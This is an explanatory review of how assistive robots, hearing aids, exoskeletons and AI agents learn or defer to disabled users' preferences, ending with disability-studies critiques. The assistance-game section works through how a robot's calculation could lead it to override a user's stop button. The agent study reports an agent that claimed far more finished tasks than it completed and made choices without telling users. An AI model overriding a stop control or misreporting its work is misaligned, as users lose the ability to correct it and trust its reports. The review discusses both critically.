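To allow for mistakes, the algorithm scores each question like this:

expected information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward function)

H stands for uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the algorithm cannot predict what the user will say. The second is high when the user's answer would be nearly random even if the algorithm knew their preferences, such as when two motions look almost the same. The best question is easy for the user to answer, but the algorithm can't predict what the answer will be.

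### Questions that show progress

A question can be informative and still annoy the person answering it. Dennler and colleagues explain that as the algorithm's estimate of the user's preferences improves, the most informative comparisons are between motions it predicts the user will like equally. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, these motions can all be mediocre. The estimate keeps improving, but the user sees motions that are no better than before and may conclude that the robot is not learning.

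An older search method called CMA-ES has the opposite problem. It tries motions near the best ones so far and moves towards those the user ranks highly. The motions improve, but they are often so alike that people struggle to rank them.

Dennler and colleagues combined the two approaches in an algorithm called CMA-ES-IG. It generates many candidates, as CMA-ES does, then sorts them into groups of similar motions and shows the user one from the middle of each group. The user therefore sees motions that are clearly different and that, on average, improve from round to round.

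In simulations with four features, choosing questions purely for information recovered the user's preferences more accurately than CMA-ES-IG did. The average scores over 30 rounds were 0.93 and 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG was more accurate, scoring 0.52 against 0.37. It also chose each question in about 5 milliseconds, while the information-based method took more than 6 seconds, a long wait between questions.

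Fourteen university students then used three algorithms to teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small tabletop robot to express emotions. For how well the algorithms adapted to them, the students rated CMA-ES-IG at 5.2 and the information-based method at 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 8. For ease of use, CMA-ES-IG scored 5.5 and plain CMA-ES scored 4.9. The students also ranked CMA-ES-IG first overall.

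The robots in this study used only four or six features, and in simulations with so few, the information-based method was at least as accurate as the algorithm the students chose. So the students seem to have chosen it for what it was like to teach, which matters if people give up on a robot that doesn't seem to improve. The study did not independently measure how well the final motions suited each student, and it did not include the people the arm is meant for. Dennler and colleagues want future studies to test people with limited mobility, who may answer through eye tracking or a sip-and-puff device, which the user operates by breathing into a tube.

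### Exoskeletons and prostheses

Exoskeletons, motorised frames that add force to the wearer's movements, were an early test of preference learning on the body. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) used a lower-body exoskeleton called Atalante. Wearers compared one walk with another and could also suggest an improvement, so they could still give feedback when neither walk was right. The algorithm consistently found walking settings they preferred.

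*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) reports that these early methods could learn at most two parameters at a time unless an expert first narrowed the search. It presents LineCoSpar, an algorithm designed to handle more parameters.

Later researchers worked on learning preferences faster and under changing conditions. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) used active querying to choose 12 comparisons between patterns of assistance. The researchers chose that number after a pilot study, to avoid tiring people or making the trials so long that they forgot the first option. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) covers preferences that vary with walking speed, or with the weight a person lifts and how tired their arm is. Its participants were nine healthy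 adults, and those in the ankle study evaluated 101 patterns of assistance at each of three speeds. That many evaluations are useful for research, but far more than a product's users could be expected to complete.

Some people can tune an assistive device themselves, so a learning algorithm is worth including only if it does better than they do. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 people without walking impairments a remote control for four timing parameters of a hip exoskeleton. The participants found a setting they liked in 11 minutes on average, and walking with it took 16.6% less energy than walking with the exoskeleton providing no assistance.

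Preference learning is more likely to help when there are more parameters. Participants in this study changed one timing at a time in 97.5% of their adjustments, which would be slow with a dozen timings. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that some guidance might help users explore the options more systematically, and an algorithm could provide that guidance.

In *A Novel Framework to Facilitate User Preferred Tuning*, Alili, Nalam and colleagues let the user of a robotic knee choose how it should move, while a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which improves by trial and error, adjusts 12 control parameters to produce that movement. The feasibility study *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions* (2026) has since applied reinforcement learning to a knee that is already on the market.

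Optimisation can also fail to help the user. In one case from *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, a participant repeatedly judged whether the current setting was better or worse than the previous one, spending 23 seconds on each. The algorithm used these answers to search for the most comfortable setting. The participant then compared the result with two other settings, switching freely between them, and preferred the one the search had started from. This is only one person, but it shows why a learning algorithm's final choice should be tested against its starting point.

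### Hearing aids that learn in daily life

Hearing aids provide the largest body of evidence from ordinary use. An audiologist usually sets the amplification with a formula based on the quietest sounds a person can hear at each pitch. The formula is designed for an average listener and does not account for whether someone in a café wants to follow a conversation or read in peace.

In 2018 Widex, a Danish hearing-aid manufacturer, introduced SoundSense Learn, which lets users compare settings wherever they are. The user opens a phone app, switches between settings A and B, and moves a slider to show which is better and by how much. The algorithm then picks the next pair. When satisfied, the user can save the result as a program for similar situations.

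The app adjusts the gain for low, middle and high pitches, with 13 possible values for each, so there are 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 settings. Identifying one of them would take at least 12 error-free yes-or-no answers. Widex's researchers expected the search to finish within 20 comparisons, which is plausible because neighbouring settings sound similar and a slider position gives more information than a simple choice. The algorithm can also learn that someone likes extra bass only when the treble is low, because it doesn't rely on a weighted sum of features.

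In the laboratory study described in both papers by Jensen and colleagues, 20 participants used SoundSense Learn in 12 sound scenes, making 20 comparisons for each scene. On a second visit, they rated recordings of their own settings and the standard ones without knowing which was which. They rated music quality at an average of 66.5 out of 100 with their own settings and 60.0 with the standard ones. Listening comfort improved significantly only in traffic noise, and speech was not significantly clearer.

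The gain of 6.5 points is real but small compared with the effect of the hearing aid's automatic system, which recognises the type of sound and changes the settings to match. In the same study, Jensen and colleagues found that the average rating for music quality was only 32.6 with that system switched off. This automatic adjustment, which was the same for everyone, improved the sound about four times as much as learning from the individual did.

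Some participants made their hearing aids worse. Jensen and colleagues think these people probably changed what they were listening for between comparisons. The study compared SoundSense Learn with standard settings that no professional had fine-tuned, so it shows that learning can improve on a formula, but not whether it can improve on a good audiologist.

Outside the laboratory, Jensen and colleagues analysed 13,813 programs that 5,448 users had saved. People made them most often at home, and television and conversation were among the most common purposes. Phone calls made up only 1.8% of the stated purposes, since it is hard to compare settings during a call. These records show that people found uses for the feature, but they don't include anyone who tried it and saved nothing.

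*Artificial Intelligence in Audiology* describes a survey of 118 experienced users, 53 of whom had tried SoundSense Learn. More than 70% of those 53 noticed an improvement in at least one setting, and 80% would recommend it. Roughly a third of the whole group therefore reported a benefit, which is a decent result for an optional feature. The survey doesn't show whether people who use the feature are less likely to abandon their hearing aids.

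Widex has also looked for patterns across its customers. In 2019, Jensen and colleagues plotted 9,690 saved programs and saw none. In 2021, a company article in Hearing Review reported that an analysis of pooled data had found clusters of preferences for particular listening situations. If the clusters are real, a new user could start from a setting that suited similar people in a similar situation.

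Few other makers of assistive systems get comparisons from so many customers. The method in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) learns from each wearer separately, partly because collecting preferences from many people is expensive.

### The effect of the starting point

Trainable hearing aids, an older type of learning hearing aid, record how the user turns the volume up or down and gradually make those changes permanent, without asking the user any questions. Mueller, Hornsby and Weber (2008), in *Using Trainable Hearing Aids to Examine Real-World Preferred Gain*, tested whether such aids find the volume their users prefer. They gave 22 experienced users aids that started either 6 decibels above or 6 decibels below the prescribed gain. After 10 to 14 days of training, each person switched to the other starting point and trained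 the aids again.

The final gain was about 9 decibels higher after the loud start than after the quiet one. If people had a fixed preferred volume and trained the hearing aids to reach it, both trials should have ended at about the same gain. The starting points were 12 decibels apart, so two weeks of learning closed only a quarter of the gap. Most of this analysis covers 12 of the 22 participants, because the others may have reached the limits of the range the aids could learn.

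Users may have stopped adjusting once the sound was acceptable, or got used to whatever they were given. In either case, the aids learned a setting that partly reflected the audiologist's first choice. The two settings were not equally good, because users were more satisfied with the loudness when they had started from the lower gain.

The manufacturer Siemens defended trainable hearing aids by improving what they could learn. In *Finding optimum gain compression and frequency shape in different listening situations*, Powers and Chalupper, who both worked for the company, argue that the first generation learned only a single overall volume, so someone who turned the aid down in loud places could end up unable to hear quiet speech. Siemens's later algorithm learned separately for soft and loud sounds, and for speech, noise and music.

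Powers and Chalupper estimate that loudness was comfortable in about 50% of situations with an untrained prescription and in 91% with the new algorithm. They also report that 14 people who trained their hearing aids for two weeks understood speech about 20% better. But the training had made soft sounds louder, which an audiologist could have done by turning up the gain. Powers and Chalupper cite the 2008 experiment for its findings on soft and loud sounds but don't address its finding about the starting point.

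In *Trainable Hearing Aids*, Mueller and Hornsby (2014) gave 20 people who were happy with their existing hearing aids new ones that started at the prescribed gain. After training the new aids for two weeks, the participants were using about 5 to 10 decibels more gain for soft and conversational speech than with their old ones. Although each participant had made at least 130 adjustments, they had not simply recreated the sound they were used to. Mueller was a consultant to Siemens at the time.

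However, the new aids had started at the higher level. Mueller and Hornsby doubt that users would have trained the aids up to that level if they had started at the users' old settings, and they warn audiologists not to start too low in the hope that users will gradually turn the volume up.

Active querying may reduce this problem because it can offer settings that a user would never reach by small turns of a dial. The Widex experiments can't confirm this, since they always began from the prescribed setting. For now, someone still has to choose a good starting setting for a learning hearing aid.

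### Predicting a starting point from a person's abilities

A system can also get a better start by using what professionals already know about the person. In *GRACE*, Liu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a model that uses scores from two standard occupational-therapy tests to predict how far someone can move their right arm. In these tests, a therapist watches the person grasp objects, pour water or touch the top of their head, and scores each movement. A robot can use the prediction to decide where to hold out a bottle or the sleeve of a shirt. The new user does not have to compare options or wear motion-capture markers.

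The robot has to get the bottle to the person while letting them use the movement they have. Bringing it right up to their hand nearly guarantees success but leaves them little to do. Holding it further away lets them do more, but they may fail to reach it. GRACE predicts the person's reach so that the robot can hold the bottle where they have to move as much as they can manage.

No disabled people took part in the training or the robot trial. Liu and colleagues collected their data from 11 people aged 20 to 30, who wore elastic resistance bands that restricted their arms in ways meant to resemble the effects of stroke, cerebral palsy and other conditions. Five of them wore the bands again for the trial, in which a robot handed them a TV remote, a prescription bottle and a water bottle. Before testing the model on each person, the researchers retrained it without that person's data.

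The participants succeeded more often with GRACE than with a robot that assumed a long reach. They also felt that they made more use of their own abilities with GRACE than with a robot that assumed a short reach. All five ranked GRACE as the most personalised method.

The model had learned to distinguish types of impairment, but there was no evidence that it could distinguish two people with the same type. Among people with the same arrangement of bands, its predictions were not significantly better than those of a model that ignored the test scores. Real impairments also involve pain, fatigue and spasms, which an elastic band doesn't reproduce. And the model predicts what someone can reach, not how far they would like to stretch for a drink, so the robot would still have to learn that from them.

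### Systems that remain uncertain

Most of the learners above ask their questions in a session and then treat their best estimate as correct. An assistance game treats asking and helping as a single problem. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person and the robot both try to achieve what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot must work this out from what the person says and does, and it keeps track of how likely it is to be wrong.

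This gives the robot a reason to ask. Suppose a feeding arm earns 10 points for approaching at the speed the user wants, earns none for the wrong speed, and loses 1 point for interrupting the meal with a question. If the arm estimates a 60% chance that the user wants a slow approach, approaching slowly without asking earns 6 points on average. Asking first earns 9, assuming the user answers correctly. Once the estimate reaches 95%, going ahead earns 9.5 on average, so the arm should stop asking. An engineer still has to decide how large the penalty for a question should be for a particular user.

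The robot also has a reason to let the user stop it. Suppose it estimates that a planned movement has a 60% chance of being worth 4 points to the user and a 40% chance of being worth −4. Carrying on is worth 0.8 points on average. If the user can stop the movement whenever it would be harmful, those cases are worth 0 instead of −4, and the average rises to 2.4. The robot does better by obeying the stop button because the user has information that it lacks.

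That advantage depends on how reliably the user can work the button. If they make the wrong choice 25% of the time, stopping good movements and allowing bad ones, obeying them is still worth 1.4 points. At 40% it is worth 0.8, the same as ignoring them, and above that ignoring them scores higher. A person with a tremor may well press the button by accident or miss it. If the robot's model treats most of their presses as errors, the robot will override them based on the same calculation that makes it defer to other people. An assistive robot therefore needs a stop control that works whatever the robot has calculated.

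## The case for giving users control

Some researchers think users of assistive systems should have much more control than a stop button, which is the least a system can offer. In their view, letting people see what a system is doing, change its settings and overrule it serves them better than predicting what they want.

One reason to give users control is that they know things a robot can't sense. Someone may tire of broccoli halfway through a meal, or want to hear the end of a friend's story before taking the next bite. Control can also be faster. With the earlier feeding arm, which has 27 possible settings, a user who knows what they want can choose from a menu in three steps instead of answering at least five questions. People may also care about doing things themselves. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) quotes a participant with quadriplegia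 who said that "feeding isn't a little thing it's a huge thing".

Steering a robot arm entirely by hand is too slow for most meals, though. Another participant in the same study, who had access to an arm with no automatic functions, estimated that picking up one piece of fruit and bringing it to his mouth would take about 45 minutes. Researchers who favour user control therefore usually propose variable autonomy, in which the user can switch between letting the system act alone, supervising it and steering it by hand.

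### Less effort without more satisfaction

Users are not necessarily happier when a robot does more of the work, though engineers long assumed they would be. Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, tested this assumption with ten people with spinal cord injuries, who practised with a robot arm for an hour or two a week over three weeks. Some controlled the arm manually and others used an autonomous mode. Both groups took about the same time to fetch objects. The autonomous mode required significantly less effort, but its users were not correspondingly more satisfied. The manual users also became markedly quicker with practice.

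*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, an earlier conference paper by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, gives more detail on what appears to be the same study. Manual users moved or turned the gripper in one direction at a time. Users of the autonomous mode clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm went to get it. Afterwards, everyone rated the arm's effect on their lives from −3 to +3. The average was 2.19 for the manual group and 2.00 for the autonomous group.

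That gap is too small to show that people prefer manual control. Scores within the autonomous group varied by much more than 0.19, and the manual group scored lower on self-esteem, where one might expect manual control to help most. Each person also used only one mode, so nobody could compare the two. It is safer to conclude that saving people effort did not make them noticeably happier with the arm.

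The conference paper also suggests that people forgive their own mistakes more readily than a robot's. Participants who needed more clicks tended to be less satisfied, and the correlation was much stronger in the autonomous group (−0.9) than in the manual group (−0.3). The study had only ten participants, so one unhappy person could account for much of the difference. The idea is still plausible, because people who fumble a cup themselves can try to do better next time, but they can only wait when a robot fumbles it.

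Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked in more detail which parts of feeding people want to control. Ten people with limited mobility tried a feeding arm in a laboratory. In the low-autonomy version, the user chose whether the fork went into the fruit vertically or at an angle, when the arm approached, and whether the arm tilted the bite or kept it level when offering it. Other versions automated one of these three decisions, sometimes with a deliberate error. Eight more people watched videos of an actor using the arm.

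Participants showed no statistically significant preference among the levels of autonomy. They agreed that the low-autonomy version took more effort than a fully automatic one they had tried earlier, but automating a single decision did not seem to help. With only ten participants, the study could not rule out a real preference. The comparison also favoured the users' own choices, because the researchers had tuned the arm so that any action a user picked would succeed.

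The comments are more informative than the scores. One participant wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything else, except that "what I do want to control is the speed". Most eaters would have an opinion on how fast a fork comes towards their face, though few have one on the angle at which it enters a strawberry. Another participant wanted the arm to work by itself until something went wrong and then ask how to proceed. Both wanted control over particular things, which a single scale from less to more autonomy can't represent.

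It may also matter who decided what the robot does when it acts alone. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, participants rated household robots with four levels of autonomy. A robot that acted autonomously largely preserved users' sense of agency if they had programmed it themselves. For riskier tasks, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, people preferred robots that gave them more control. So users may be able to delegate a task and still feel in control if they decide beforehand what the robot will do.

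### Ten meals at home

Nanavati and colleagues assumed that things would go wrong when they built the feeding arm that Jonathan Ko used at home. With Tyler Schrenk, the team's first community researcher, they listed what could interrupt a meal. The user might cough, take half a bite or get drawn into a conversation. The fork might miss, the food might fall off, or background noise might stop the voice control from working. Schrenk pointed out that users could fix many of these problems themselves if the system let them.

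The arm therefore has three levels of control. While it moves by itself, the user supervises and can pause it at any time. Pausing lets the user choose what to do next. The user can also take over completely, either moving the fork in straight lines or turning the arm's joints one at a time.

Five participants and Ko first used the arm for one meal each in an office, a conference room or a cafeteria. They chose their own food, including pizza, salmon and a sandwich. The median time per bite ranged from 1 minute to 2 minutes 26 seconds, while people without disabilities take 18 to 30 seconds. The slowest participant had used the arm before an update made it 66% faster. The arm picked up food on 65% to 88% of attempts, depending on the user. It then stopped within reach of the mouth 94% of the time for one user and every time for the other five.

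Users resolved 47 problems through the app, and researchers stepped in 24 times. One man accounted for 22 of the 47, many of them caused by pop-ups that covered the app on his phone. Without him, the totals are 25 and 21, so users handled only slightly more than half of the problems. But the researchers had not shown users how to customise the arm or steer it by hand, so these meals tested only part of the system.

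Users felt more in control and more independent than when a carer fed them, and five of the six reported a mental workload below the usual baseline for such tasks. However, the arm's grades on a standard usability questionnaire ranged from A+ to F. The F came from a man who could sometimes feed himself with his own technique and thought the arm would suit people who didn't have that option.

Ko then used all of the arm's features. He ate in his wheelchair on three of the five days and in bed on the other two, so the positions of his head, the plate and the table kept changing. Before each meal he checked the points the arm passed through and moved them if necessary, for instance so the arm would clear his laptop. He called this level of customisation "the sweet spot" and said he didn't want to have to write code.

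The hardest problem was the light, because reflections and shadows sometimes made the arm's face detection so unreliable that Ko would not let it approach by itself. He didn't want it near his eyes. He could steer the fork to his mouth manually, but this took many separate movements. He therefore changed the position where the arm rests after picking up food, so that one button press would turn a single joint and swing the fork to his mouth.

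The engineers had not thought of this approach. Ko found it because he could change the arm's positions directly and test the results. A preference-learning algorithm could not have found it by asking him to compare the usual approaches, since none of them worked in that light.

Ko also mixed the levels of control when picking up food. Sometimes he let the arm move above the plate, then paused it and controlled the rest of the movement himself. He said he would have been frustrated if the arm had kept repeating a failed attempt and he could not take over. Without his help, the arm picked up at least 80% of the bites in five of the ten meals and delivered at least 80% in six. An occupational therapist judged that he had gone from depending on others at meals to needing someone on standby.

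The one thing Ko did not want to control was the arm's map of nearby obstacles, such as the wheelchair or bed, which it uses to avoid collisions. When the researchers showed him the map and discussed ways to customise it, he replied, "Totally automate that. Just the thought of it makes my head hurt." Nanavati and colleagues nevertheless conclude that users must be able to customise the map, because the arm offered only a few ready-made ones. Ko's reaction suggests that it would be better for the arm to build the map and let the user correct it.

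### Changing a robot by talking to it

A settings menu can include only the settings its designers thought of. To find out what people might ask for, Jenamani and colleagues interviewed 21 people who need help with meals, including two community researchers, Aimee Whitneck and Benjamin Howe. They watched videos of a robot at work and described what they would want from it.

They came up with 46 types of request, many of which conflicted. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as possible until it neared their head, while another had a tracheostomy, a breathing tube in the neck, and had to eat slowly. One wanted the robot to make more decisions during social meals, but for another, pressing a switch and then waiting for something to happen would feel like losing control. Some expected their wishes to change during the day as they tired, or over the years as their condition progressed.

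No menu could cover all of this without becoming a burden itself, so the mealtime robot FEAST takes requests in ordinary language. It runs on behaviour trees, programs that arrange small steps such as "pick up food" or "wait for a nod" into a branching order. Some steps have settings. The tree for picking up a bite, for example, sets the speed (low, medium or high), how long the robot waits before continuing by itself, and whether it asks for confirmation first.

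Suppose a user says, "Always move as fast as possible." The system then works as follows:

1. A language model receives the request and a description of the trees, and proposes changes in a fixed format. Here it would set the speed to high in every tree that has a speed setting.
2. Ordinary software checks that the format is correct and that every step and setting exists. If not, the model gets up to three more tries.
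3. The software then checks that each new value lies within a range that the engineers consider safe. The model can also add a step, but only a pause, a wait for a gesture or a retreat from positions that the engineers have tested.
4. If the changes pass, the robot adopts them, and a language model writes the user a short summary.

The language model never moves the arm directly. Jenamani and colleagues judge that FEAST can handle 36 of the 46 types of request, compared with 17 for the arm that Ko used. The comparison probably favours FEAST, because they assessed their own system against requests they had collected while designing it.

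Whitneck and Howe each used the robot for three meals at home: one alone, one in front of the television and one with company. It picked up food on 106 of 122 attempts and delivered 70 of 76 bites. It also gave them drinks and wiped their mouths. Whitneck, whose companion sat directly across from the robot, had it pull back after every bite. Howe didn't need this because his companion sat elsewhere. But the robot normally approached when a user's mouth opened, and Howe didn't want it to do that while he was talking. He recorded a few examples of holding his mouth open for longer, and a language model wrote a detector for that gesture.

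The safety checks don't test whether a change is what the user meant. Whitneck asked to end each sip by pressing a button, and the language model applied the button to the fork and the mouth wipe too. Every change was safe, so the software accepted it. Whitneck noticed, asked the robot how it would now decide that a bite was over, and after several attempts spelled out a separate rule for each tool. Whitneck could fix the mistake because the robot could answer questions, but those answers also came from a language model, which could be wrong about the robot's settings.

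### Software that stops to ask

Users can overrule a system only if they know it has made a choice. Someone watching a feeding arm can see the fork heading for the wrong piece of chicken, but the person whose software agent chose their sparkling water had no warning of the choice.

Such unannounced choices were common in that field study by Peng and colleagues. The four blind and low-vision participants gave an agent 576 tasks that it could in principle carry out. It reported finishing 484 but completed only 189 correctly. In another 182 cases, the request left something open, such as a travel date or which of several equally cheap products to buy, and the agent went ahead anyway. The participants rarely realised there was a choice. One said, "Without this interview I wouldn't know there were several choices".

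Morae, the agent that Peng and colleagues built in response, checks at each step whether to pause. It first takes any action needed to reveal the options, such as sorting products by price. A language model then generates and answers questions about whether several options fit the request and whether the user has left out something important. If so, Morae gathers any detail still needed for an informed decision, then plays a tone and presents the options in a form that a screen reader can navigate.

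Ten other blind and low-vision people compared Morae with two agents, including OpenAI's Operator. On average, they made 4.0 choices that matched their preferences with Morae and 3.0 with Operator. They took longer with Morae, averaging 129 seconds rather than 87, but all ten preferred it. The extra time would be worth it for a nonrefundable flight, though it may not be for a bottle of water.

Morae often misjudged when to pause. In a test on 256 tasks, about 60% of its pauses came at the right point, and it missed about 30% of the points where it should have paused. Operator was slightly worse at pausing but completed 56% of the tasks that needed no pause, compared with Morae's 45%. These agents date from 2025, so their completion rates are out of date, but the problem remains because even a perfectly competent agent can't tell which flavour someone wants from a request that doesn't mention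 flavour.

Remembering past choices would help with that, and could let preference learning and user control work together. If a user always buys lime, the agent could suggest lime and show that there are alternatives. One participant was happy to let the agent carry on by itself but thought other people might want more pauses, and suggested letting users set how often it stops. Peng and colleagues propose learning each user's threshold for pausing, with payments triggering a pause more readily than scrolling.

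### Learning needs without learning disabilities

People who want control may still accept a system that learns. Six disabled people working with Kashyap and colleagues imagined a robot helping them at a restaurant, and a generative AI tool turned their descriptions into storyboards. They wanted high-level control and felt too much automation could be restrictive. For example, one participant imagined deciding to make a toast and telling the robot to lift the glass.

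Participants also considered it essential for the robot to learn, including how small to cut the food and how to recognise its user's voice in a noisy room. One participant suggested a "teaching mode" for showing the robot what they liked. But participants did not want it to learn about their disabilities. One said, "I think that the robot shouldn't know...our disabilities".

This rules out some learning methods that engineers find convenient. GRACE, the model that predicts how far someone can reach, starts from their clinical test scores. A robot that used it at a restaurant would have a numerical record of the person's impairment before the meal began. A robot that learned from being told "hold the glass closer" could end up holding the glass in the same position without that record.

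Kashyap and colleagues suggest that robots respond to visible symptoms without inferring a diagnosis, but this distinction is hard to maintain in practice. One participant said that friends can tell when he is tired because his hand shakes more, and he hoped the robot would notice such things too. A robot that records a tremor every evening holds information about a disability, even without a diagnosis. The participants' requests may have more to do with who can see this information and what the robot does with it.

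Participants also wanted the robot to anticipate some needs, such as planning a route out of the restaurant as the meal ended. They welcomed this kind of prediction because repeated commands would interrupt the conversation. However, none of them used a robot in the study, so they didn't test whether one could always stay under their control without ever needing instructions.

### The limits of control

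Control takes attention that people may want to give to something else. Ko had hoped to eat breakfast and a snack while working, but couldn't because he had to watch the arm and because he writes by dictation, which is impossible while chewing. He did manage to eat while watching television, while a carer ate with him, and while a carer did the laundry. By the end of the week he had decided that food deserved his attention more than work did, but someone with a deadline might decide otherwise.

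Badly chosen settings can take even more attention. Whitneck set the robot to wait 100 seconds before offering the next bite at a social meal, then kept watching the countdown while trying to follow the conversation. Whitneck also wanted plenty of ranch dressing on potato wedges but little on chicken, which meant changing the robot's single setting for dipping depth between bites. Writing a full set of requests for each new place seemed like unnecessary work too. Whitneck suggested that users describe where they are eating and let the robot propose settings based on what they had liked before, which would be preference learning with the user making the final decision.

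Some people find it difficult to give commands. Two of the six people in the first trial of Ko's arm used voice control or a mouth joystick, which they couldn't operate while chewing or talking. They had the two longest bite times. Everyone who used the feeding arms could operate an app or give spoken commands, and Kim and colleagues excluded people who scored below a cut-off on a test of memory and thinking, so these studies provide no evidence about people with dementia who need help to eat and can't keep track of a menu of settings.

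Other users could steer the robot but would rather not. In the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, one participant disliked going "step by step" and just wanted the robot to bring the food. Participants said they would accept about 30% of pick-ups and 25% of deliveries failing in exchange for a more autonomous robot. Those with greater mobility limitations also rated the robot significantly higher on the questions about autonomy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think people who can move more expect more from a robot, which would also fit the F grade from the man who could sometimes feed himself.

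The home studies show what is possible with a lot of support. All three participants were community researchers who had helped develop the systems and co-authored the papers. Researchers set up the arm before each of Ko's meals, and one monitored the software while he ate. During Whitneck's and Howe's six meals, experimenters intervened 18 times and answered 20 questions. The researchers' presence could also make the arm look worse. Ko thought that without researchers waiting for him, he could have taken a bite, worked for half an hour and taken another. His carers said that when he was in a hurry, they would feed him themselves.

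A more basic gap in the evidence is that none of these studies compared a system that users control with one that had learned their preferences well. The autonomous modes that Kim and Bhattacharjee tested behaved the same way for everyone, and the agents that Peng and colleagues compared with Morae had not learned what their users liked. The studies give good reason to prefer control to a machine that guesses, but they don't show that people would still want to make every choice if the machine usually guessed right.

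Even users with full access to the controls can change only what the designers made adjustable. Ko wanted the fork to come up from below his line of sight, but it kept approaching at eye level whatever he changed. Whitneck planned to set a much longer wait next time, but the longest wait FEAST allows before picking up a bite is 100 seconds. If the same limit applies between bites, only an engineer can change it.

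## The case for disabled people setting the problem

Before anyone eats with a feeding arm, someone has decided to build an arm and chosen which of its movements users can adjust. Disability scholars think disabled people should make those decisions, or at least share them. They do not expect better preference learning or more settings to make up for a badly chosen problem.

### The medical and social models

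The medical model treats disability as a fact about a person's body or mind. On this view, if someone can't climb stairs, the problem is their legs, and the solution is to restore their ability to climb or find a substitute for it. The social model distinguishes impairment, a bodily difference such as deafness, from disability, the exclusion that people with impairments face because of how others have arranged the world.

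*Disability Studies as a Source of Critical Inquiry* (Mankoff, Hayes and Kasnitz, 2010), which introduced these ideas to assistive-technology researchers, illustrates the difference with a town where everyone uses sign language. A deaf person there still can't hear but may not be disabled.

Disability activists in Britain and the United States developed this way of thinking in the 1970s, in opposition to a rehabilitation system in which clinicians made the important decisions. Their movement's best-known slogan, "nothing about us without us", is a demand that disabled people take part in any decision that concerns them, including what counts as a problem.

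The two models lead engineers to different work. The medical model leads them to build screen readers, communication aids and faster typing, and it makes progress easy to measure. The social model directs their attention to the doorway or the web page. Mankoff and colleagues point out that under the social model a software designer partly decides who is disabled, because a badly designed program shuts out people who could have used a better one.

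### The missing option

Preference learning can only pick the best of the options it is given. The disability-studies argument builds on that limit in three steps:

1. Designers draw up the options before the system asks its first question, and most designers are not disabled.
2. Designers who misunderstand disabled people's lives may leave out what users want most.
3. More feedback can't reveal the omission, because each answer only compares options already on the list.

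So a system can learn a user's preferences perfectly and still optimise the wrong thing.

The stair-climbing wheelchair is a favourite example. *Disability Dongle* (2022), an essay by Liz Jackson, Alex Haagaard and Rua Williams on CASTAC's anthropology blog, recounts how Jackson drew attention to a tweet showing such a chair at the foot of some steps. By the next morning, well over a thousand people had quoted the tweet. The writer Ani Kayode Somtochukwu added two arrows to the picture, one pointing to the chair and labelled "machine nobody asked for", and the other pointing to a ramp just visible behind the stairs.

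Suppose an algorithm learns how fast a stair-climbing wheelchair should climb and how far its seat should tilt. A user values the worst setting at 1 point, the best at 4 and a ramp at 9. Perfect learning can take the user from 1 point to 4. It can't provide the other 5 points, however many questions the user answers, because nobody included a ramp among the algorithm's options.

The algorithm would not detect that something was wrong, because under the Bradley–Terry rule only the difference between two rewards affects the answer. A second user who loathes the chair might value the same two settings at −9 and −6. Both users prefer the better setting by 3 points, so both pick it about 95% of the time, although one would use the chair and the other would leave it in the garage. Letting people answer "neither" would distinguish the two users, but an engineer still couldn't learn from their answers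 that a ramp was needed.

The argument shows that the best option may be missing, not that it usually is. Disabled designers can overlook things too. The ramp is also an unusually easy case because it was already in the picture. Someone visiting a friend on the second floor of a building without a lift has no ramp to use, and might put a stair-climbing chair first on their own list.

Disabled people considering a stair-climbing wheelchair would want to know things that are irrelevant to its climbing algorithm, such as its price and size. In The Daily Beast's *The Tech Industry's Sudden Interest in Disabled People Is Hollow Inspiration Porn*, a disabled writer quoted a price of $40,536 for one such chair and asked whether it would fit in a Nissan Versa.

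Mankoff and colleagues give a less obvious example from autism research. Engineers have built many tools that teach autistic children to approach other children in the expected way. A learning system could adapt such a tool to each child by choosing the prompts that child responds to best. But it would never produce a tool that teaches the other children how to approach an autistic classmate, which Mankoff and colleagues suggest adding. They quote an autistic writer who would much rather hear an interesting fact about grasshoppers than a remark about the weather.

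Their own project had started from a similarly narrow list. They designed a record-keeping system around the needs of teachers and other staff who worked with autistic children. They were reading disability studies while the system was in use in schools, and they began to see that the same technology could give the pupils more power. To see this, they had to ask who the software was for, but they did not have to change it.

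### Disability dongles and technoableism

The argument needs evidence that designers misunderstand what disabled people want. In *A Community Response to a #DisabilityDongle*, Jackson (2019) named the result of such a misunderstanding a "disability dongle", a well-meant, elegant but "useless solution to a problem we never knew we had".

The longest example in the CASTAC essay is Lechal, a vibrating shoe for guiding blind people that the engineer Anirudh Sharma began developing in India in 2011. The company's website presented the white cane as a problem because it had changed little in more than 100 years. Jackson, Haagaard and Williams reply that blind people kept the cane because it is reliable, fairly cheap and does what they need. Within months of Lechal's launch, American students were on the news for inventing their own vibrating shoe. Lechal went on sale, but its listings on Amazon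 and Best Buy were gone by 2022. Its average score on Amazon was 2.5 out of 5 after the three writers excluded nine unverified ratings and reviews.

A few customer reviews can't show why a product failed, and the writers chose their examples to make a point. They don't estimate how many assistive devices are dongles. Their definition is hard to test. They extend the criticism to Innomake, an Austrian shoe attachment that detects obstacles, although one of the two people behind it has a visual impairment and the company says disabled people took part at every stage. They argue that the designers still chose the questions and decided which answers mattered. That may be true, but if Innomake can still be a dongle, it is unclear what evidence would show that a device isn't one.

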